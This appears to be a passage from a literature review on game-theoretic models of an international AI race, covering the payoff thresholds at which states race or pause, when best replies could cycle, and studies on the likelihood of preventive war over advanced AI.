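*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause but cannot sabotage each other. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner raced, there is a 0.15 probability of a catastrophe in which both sides lose *C*. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing is dominant when *C* is below about 1.6 and pausing is dominant when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state does best by matching the other, and there is also a mixed equilibrium, which the paper does not analyse. The formulas never produce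 a best-reply cycle, which would require one state to do best by matching its rival and the other by differing.

None of these three results depends on mixed strategies. Best responses could cycle if a state could hide its project, if its rival would rather sabotage it than lose the race, and if the state had no reason to build when sabotage was certain.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess three scenarios using a framework of variables that affect preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than as an attempt to prevent one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives practical reasons for doubting threats of attack: neither country could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons, intelligence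 would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking.
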